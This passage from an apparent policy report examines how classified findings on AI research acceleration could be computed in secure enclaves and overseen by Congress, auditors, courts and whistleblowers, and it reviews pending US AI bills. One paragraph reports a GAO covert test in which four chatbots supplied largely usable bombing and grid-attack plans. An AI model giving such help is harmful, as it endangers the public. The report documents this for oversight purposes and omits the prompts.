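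The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers had to rely on the chips and the attestation to keep Google out. Academic researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave, in some cases with physical access to the machine. The NSA would probably want its own building for a classified hacking test, but the enclaves' protection may well be good enough for a company's research statistics.

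The center could use the same design for acceleration data. The developer would enter the dated scores of its internal models, and the center's program would fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it. The output would be the ratio of the two slopes:

acceleration = (points gained per year after the date) / (points gained per year before it)

If the scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the enclave would return 1.9 and a margin of error.

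| Party | Puts in | Sees | Learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Dated scores of its models | Its own data, the program and, if agreed, the result | How the center measures acceleration |
| The center | The program | The program and the result | The rate and its margin of error, but no individual score |
| Operator of the machine | The enclave | Encrypted material | When a calculation ran and roughly how large it was |

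The center would learn how fast the company was speeding up, but not how many unreleased models it had or how good each one was. A similar program could estimate *r* from research effort and algorithmic gains. The result would still be the center's product, so an official could classify it. A thief who broke into the center would find one number instead of a company's research history.

Even if an enclave returns only a single number each time, the center can sometimes combine several answers to work out one developer's rate. Suppose five developers enter their rates and the enclave returns an average of 1.8. If the center then leaves one developer out and gets 1.7, it can calculate that the missing rate is 5 × 1.8 − 4 × 1.7 = 2.2. The parties can prevent this by fixing the list of questions in advance or adding a little random noise to every answer.

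False or selective data are harder to deal with. Attestation proves that the agreed program ran, but not that the developer entered its true and complete records. The margin of error in METR's benchmark estimate did not account for the choice of which models to include, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A developer could therefore shift the result by leaving out a few models, without falsifying any scores.

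As a partial remedy, the developer could send the center a fingerprint of each score on the day the score is recorded. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the scores, but the enclave could later use them to check that the developer had not changed or dropped any scores. Someone inside the company would still have to confirm that the scores were recorded honestly in the first place. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and they could confirm this without a security clearance.

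## Who can check classified findings

Outside evaluators at a company can confirm that the company has kept honest records, but not that the government has drawn the right conclusion from them. Suppose the center concludes from a developer's confidential figures that AI has tripled the developer's pace of research. To hold the agency accountable for that finding, people outside it must be able to see the evidence, demand reasons and impose consequences. If an official classifies the finding but leaves it at the Commerce Department, fewer people may read it. Moving it to the NSA also changes many of the people responsible for checking it.

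| | Finding held by the center | Finding held by the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| House committees | Science | Intelligence, Armed Services |
| Senate committees | Commerce | Intelligence, Armed Services |
| Inspector general | The Commerce Department's | The NSA's own and the Defense Department's |
| Who can halt an inspector's audit | Nobody in the department | The Secretary of Defense, on some subjects |
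| Requests from the public | The agency needs an exemption that fits the record | A 1959 statute also protects unclassified information about the NSA's activities |
| Employees who report problems | Ordinary federal whistleblower law | Separate rules for intelligence employees |

### Two sets of committees

Commercial confidentiality does little to keep a finding from Congress. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and agencies normally hand over confidential business data when a committee formally asks. The House science committee or the Senate commerce committee could therefore see both the finding and the company's figures. They could then question officials, issue subpoenas or change the center's budget.

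The Justice Department recognizes this right for committees but treats most requests from individual members like requests from the public. That may be one reason the letters about the center in summer 2026 got no public answers. Some of the letter writers will soon have more power, because Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises from incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies.

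If the Commerce Department classifies the finding, the same committees still have jurisdiction. Members of Congress may read classified material because of the office they hold, but their staff need clearances. A member could not show the finding to an uncleared AI researcher or question a witness about it in open session.

If the NSA holds the finding, oversight falls to the intelligence and armed services committees, which have secure offices and many more cleared staff than the science committee. Intelligence agencies must by law keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities without waiting for a request. The center has no such duty to the science committee. But the NSA could argue that testing an American company's model is cybersecurity work and not an intelligence activity, and the White House order that set up the classified benchmark doesn't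 require a report to any committee. The armed services committees oversee the NSA whether or not the testing counts as intelligence, though the benchmark would compete for their time with weapons, bases and military pay.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make the NSA's role in testing mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information about training and safety tests, before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, but not to the science committee, which oversees NIST.

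A select committee on AI could cover both agencies. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January 2027, had not ruled one out as of October. But Lau and colleagues note that some incoming chairs were lobbying against the committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

The intelligence committees can press the NSA in private and cut its budget, but they struggle to tell the public what they find. Both chambers have procedures for releasing classified information over a president's objection, but neither appears ever to have done so.

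### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can demand an agency's records, including company data, and must protect them as the agency would. Its auditors could compare the center's finding with the figures behind it and recommend changes, though they cannot order any. Some auditors hold security clearances, so classification alone does not bar them from seeing the records. The GAO can sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but not if the president has designated the activity they concern as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Tests of American commercial models don't obviously fit that description.

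In practice, the GAO depends heavily on requests from Congress. In 2008 its head, David Walker, told a Senate subcommittee that the office had space at the NSA but was not using it, because nobody in Congress was asking for work there.

The GAO can also run its own tests. In spring 2026, its staff covertly asked four popular chatbots for help with bombings and attacks on the power grid, and all four supplied largely usable plans. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the public report leaves out the prompts and the recipes. Omitting them let the GAO inform the public without helping attackers, but this kind of test works only on products that anyone can use, not on unreleased models or a company's research records.

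Inspectors general investigate their own departments. The Commerce Department's inspector general can read everything the center holds, including company secrets, and the Secretary of Commerce has no power to stop an audit. The inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department have investigators with security clearances who can examine raw test results. However, the Secretary of Defense may stop the department's inspector general from auditing intelligence and some other sensitive subjects if national security requires it. Congress must then receive the reasons.

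Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. In September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them.

### Courts, declassification panels and whistleblowers

A judge can order an agency to release a record if the agency fails to justify keeping it secret. For a company's secrets, the judge mainly asks whether the company keeps the information private, which ordinary evidence can establish. For a classified finding, the judge has to assess an official's prediction that its release would damage national security, and judges rarely reject these predictions. The requester's lawyer usually may not see the record, even when the judge does, so nobody who has read it argues for releasing it.

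In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a fatal crash from the victims' widows, though the justices had not read it. When the report became public decades later, it contained a good deal about poor maintenance but little about secret equipment.

Moving a finding to the NSA gives the government another legal ground for withholding it. The National Security Agency Act of 1959 protects information about the agency's activities, and courts let the NSA refuse records requests under that law without showing that the information is classified. This strengthens Hickok's complaint that the public cannot obtain the benchmark's criteria or results through requests. The protection applies less clearly to the rules for choosing trusted partners, because the Treasury and Homeland Security helped design them.

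Unlike company secrets, classified findings are subject to a formal review of whether they should stay secret. Anyone may ask an agency to consider releasing a classified document and, if it refuses, appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several agencies. In most of the cases it has decided, the panel has released at least part of what the agency withheld. People with authorized access may also challenge a classification, so a developer's cleared employee could object that a score for the company's model should not be secret. Both routes are slow. A requester may wait a year for the agency's first answer and several more for the panel's, by which time a finding about AI research would be largely out of date.

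Employees face different rules at the two agencies. Suppose a tester at the center believes that superiors have buried evidence of a serious danger to the public. The tester's options depend on what the finding contains and who classified it:

- If the finding is unclassified and reveals no company secrets, federal law may protect the tester even for going to a newspaper.
- If it reveals company secrets, the Trade Secrets Act probably removes that protection, but the tester can still go to an inspector general or Congress.
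- If the Secretary of Commerce classified it, the tester may still take it to Congress, provided that it reveals no intelligence sources or methods.
- If an intelligence agency classified it, the same law protects a report to an inspector general but not one made directly to Congress.

That law does not cover the NSA's own employees. They can report an "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Here too, the NSA could argue that testing a commercial model is not an intelligence activity. An agency's head might also withhold a complaint. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld one about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible.

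### Outside researchers and the public

Outsiders often see little even when nothing is classified. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. But a company can share its own secrets, as Anthropic did when it let METR publish an estimate of its acceleration. Once an official classifies the government's finding, the company's consent is no longer enough to release it.

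Outside experts are useful because they look for mistakes in testing methods. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking would count the task as solved, even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way. A classified test could have the same flaw, and a committee lawyer who reads only the scores would probably not notice. The AP article also contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles and share the data with the public.

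### The telephone-records program

The best-documented case of secret oversight involves the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The records contained phone numbers, call times and durations, but not conversations. From May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the collection under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

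The intelligence and judiciary committees received classified information about the program. Before Congress voted to renew the law in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department prepared a classified description of the program for other members to read. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House, and as a result many newly elected representatives probably voted without knowing about the program.

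This system did catch one serious failure. In early 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton found that a central privacy rule had never worked effectively. For several months the agency generally needed the court's approval before searching the records for a particular number.

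Secret oversight was much less successful at deciding whether the program was lawful or useful. Only government lawyers argued before the court, and no judge fully explained in writing why the law allowed bulk collection until August 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, had warned for years that the government relied on a secret reading of the law, but he could not tell voters what it was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, and Wyden knew this was wrong but could not publicly correct it.

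After the leak, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency whose members hold clearances, examined the program. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the telephone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program and called for its end. The other two disagreed about the law and wanted to keep the program with more safeguards. In May 2015 a federal appeals court also ruled that section 215 did not authorize the program, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection the following month.

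The case is strong evidence that cleared overseers alone are not enough, since committees and judges with access to the evidence let the program continue for seven years. Ignorance was part of the problem, but many members who knew about the program supported it. Before 2013, no outside body had both asked whether the program worked and published an answer. Still, the case doesn't show that the government must publish everything, because the board's members read secret files and published a judgment that ordinary readers could follow.

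### Overclassification and interrupted briefings

Official reviews have repeatedly found that agencies classify too much. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission concluded that security rules encouraged overclassification and kept agencies from sharing information. The same year, when pressed before a House subcommittee, Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official, guessed that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be secret. In January 2022 the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, wrote to two senators that deficiencies in the classification system harmed both national security and democratic aims.

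None of these officials was discussing AI tests, but the incentives are probably much the same. Officials rarely face a penalty for classifying too much, but they may lose their careers if they fail to protect dangerous information.

Secret oversight also depends on agencies continuing to brief their overseers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that intelligence sharing with Congress and across the government had slowed during Trump's second term and had sometimes stopped. *‘Little lily pads’*, as The Straits Times titled the report, draws on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. Two of them said that reports to lawmakers and their staff from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, briefly stopped twice. The first halt came in June 2025, within days of the American attack on Iran, and the second in January 2026, after US forces had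 seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Her office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025, and her successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed those briefings.

Reuters' sources also said that the CIA had stopped co-writing joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which brings together the views of 18 agencies. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in providing assessments, and an official in the director's office described the number of assessments as close to "historic trendlines". Neither denial addresses the halts in reports to Congress.

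The report suggests that briefings can stop when lawmakers need them most, but its sources are anonymous and the halts were short, so it doesn't show that Congress has generally lost access. Clayton now also leads the Super Intelligence Force, so the official responsible for coordinating AI policy also influences what the intelligence committees learn.

### Whether cleared oversight is enough

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions on AI safety are "of immense public consequence" and that officials should explain them in public. On this view, even a thorough closed briefing is not enough, because the people who bear the risk cannot judge the reasons or vote on them.

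Defenders of classified review can reply that open reviews often have less evidence to work with. Cleared investigators can read training methods, unreleased results and transcripts of successful attacks, which no company would publish. For its study of CIA interrogation, the Senate intelligence committee's staff examined more than six million pages of agency records, far more than journalists could have obtained. Publication can also cause harm, as publishing the attack plans in the GAO's test would have.

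The reply justifies keeping much of the evidence secret, but it is a weaker argument for keeping the conclusions secret. The Senate committee, for example, released a summary of several hundred pages while the full study stayed classified. The reply is also a stronger argument for secrecy about hacking tools and weapons than about acceleration data, since knowing the overall rate of acceleration would help a rival very little.

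### Remedies and their weaknesses

One remedy is to publish a summary of each classified finding. Since 2015 Congress has required something similar for important opinions of the surveillance court. However, the agency would write the summary and could make it accurate but misleadingly mild. Anthropic's public description of its own speedup, for example, was milder than its private estimate. Summaries can also be late. The Senate committee approved its interrogation study in December 2012, and the public summary appeared two years later, after a long dispute over redactions.

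Published criteria would let developers and the public know what the government is looking for. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give officials 180 days to publish a definition of a "covered artificial intelligence system", including the capabilities that matter for national or economic security. The definition would be a public counterpart to the NSA's secret threshold, but it would not show whether officials had applied it correctly. People could reasonably disagree about criteria for acceleration in particular, such as when an AI "leads" a research project.

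Fixed declassification dates would keep findings from staying secret by default. The usual ten years is far too long for this subject, given that Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A better rule might be to release a finding when the company releases the model, or after a year if it never does. But even a year could be too late to act on a warning, and officials would probably want the power to extend the date.

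Outside reviewers with security clearances could check both a classified finding and its public summary. Candidates include the federally funded research centers proposed as assessors for the NSA's benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. They would not need to replace those reviews to check them.

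A more serious weakness is that the executive branch controls the reviewers' access. Gabbard's office revoked the clearances of current and former intelligence officials in 2025. In January that year, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the privacy board that had investigated the telephone records, leaving the board without a quorum. Even with a quorum, the board would need a new mandate to review AI tests, because its current one covers counterterrorism.

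The last remedy is a duty to notify Congress when a model or a company crosses a threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, comes fairly close to creating that duty. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers with access to unredacted records. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could restrict the model, and Congress would receive each order.

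However, the summary describes no separate notice to Congress of the verifier's warning if the secretary did nothing. The threshold is also very high, since it requires a present or impending risk of an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A sharp rise in the pace of research alone would not meet it. And if a committee were notified but not allowed to discuss the notice publicly, its members would be in the position Wyden was in before 2013.

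### What the bills would require of the center

None of the main bills appears to require the center to publish a summary of a classified finding or to release it by a fixed date.

| Bill | Publication | Reports to Congress | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, June 2026 text | The center may publish its evaluations | Yearly, to House Science and Senate Commerce | Consultation with companies, academics and nonprofits |
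| S. 3952, February 2026 | The center may release combined, anonymous data | Yearly, on the work of its consortium | A consortium that includes researchers and companies |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers publish redacted audits | Each emergency order, plus reports every six months | Licensed verifiers, court review, GAO reports on the verifiers |

H.R. 9363 would let the center conduct classified evaluations under agreements with developers, removing the doubt about its "unclassified" mission. The yearly report would have to cover emerging capabilities that could affect national or economic security, which could include AI that does AI research. But the House Science Committee text would exempt everything a company provides from freedom-of-information requests and forbid its publication without the company's consent. Governments also could not use the information to regulate the company's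 related activities. This restriction would encourage companies to share acceleration data, but it would also limit what officials could do if the data were alarming.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, goes further. It would let a company decide which of its submissions were confidential, and only the company and the center could see them. Read literally, that would keep out not only the NSA but also the GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general, although a court might not read it so strictly. The center could still publish an industry-wide rate of acceleration based on the combined data.

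An earlier House draft would have written the center into law and had licensed auditors report to it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act instead gives the main powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and its sponsors' summary does not mention the center. The Act would do more than the other two bills to open secret decisions to challenge. An emergency order would need a stated basis and an expiry date, and a developer could challenge it at a hearing and then in court. Anthropic did not have those protections when the government suspended its models in June.

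Anthropic has since offered lawmakers its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Politico reported in November that Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require developers to report on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that largely builds its own successors, and to submit to audits of it. Those audits would probably need acceleration data. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the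 changes.
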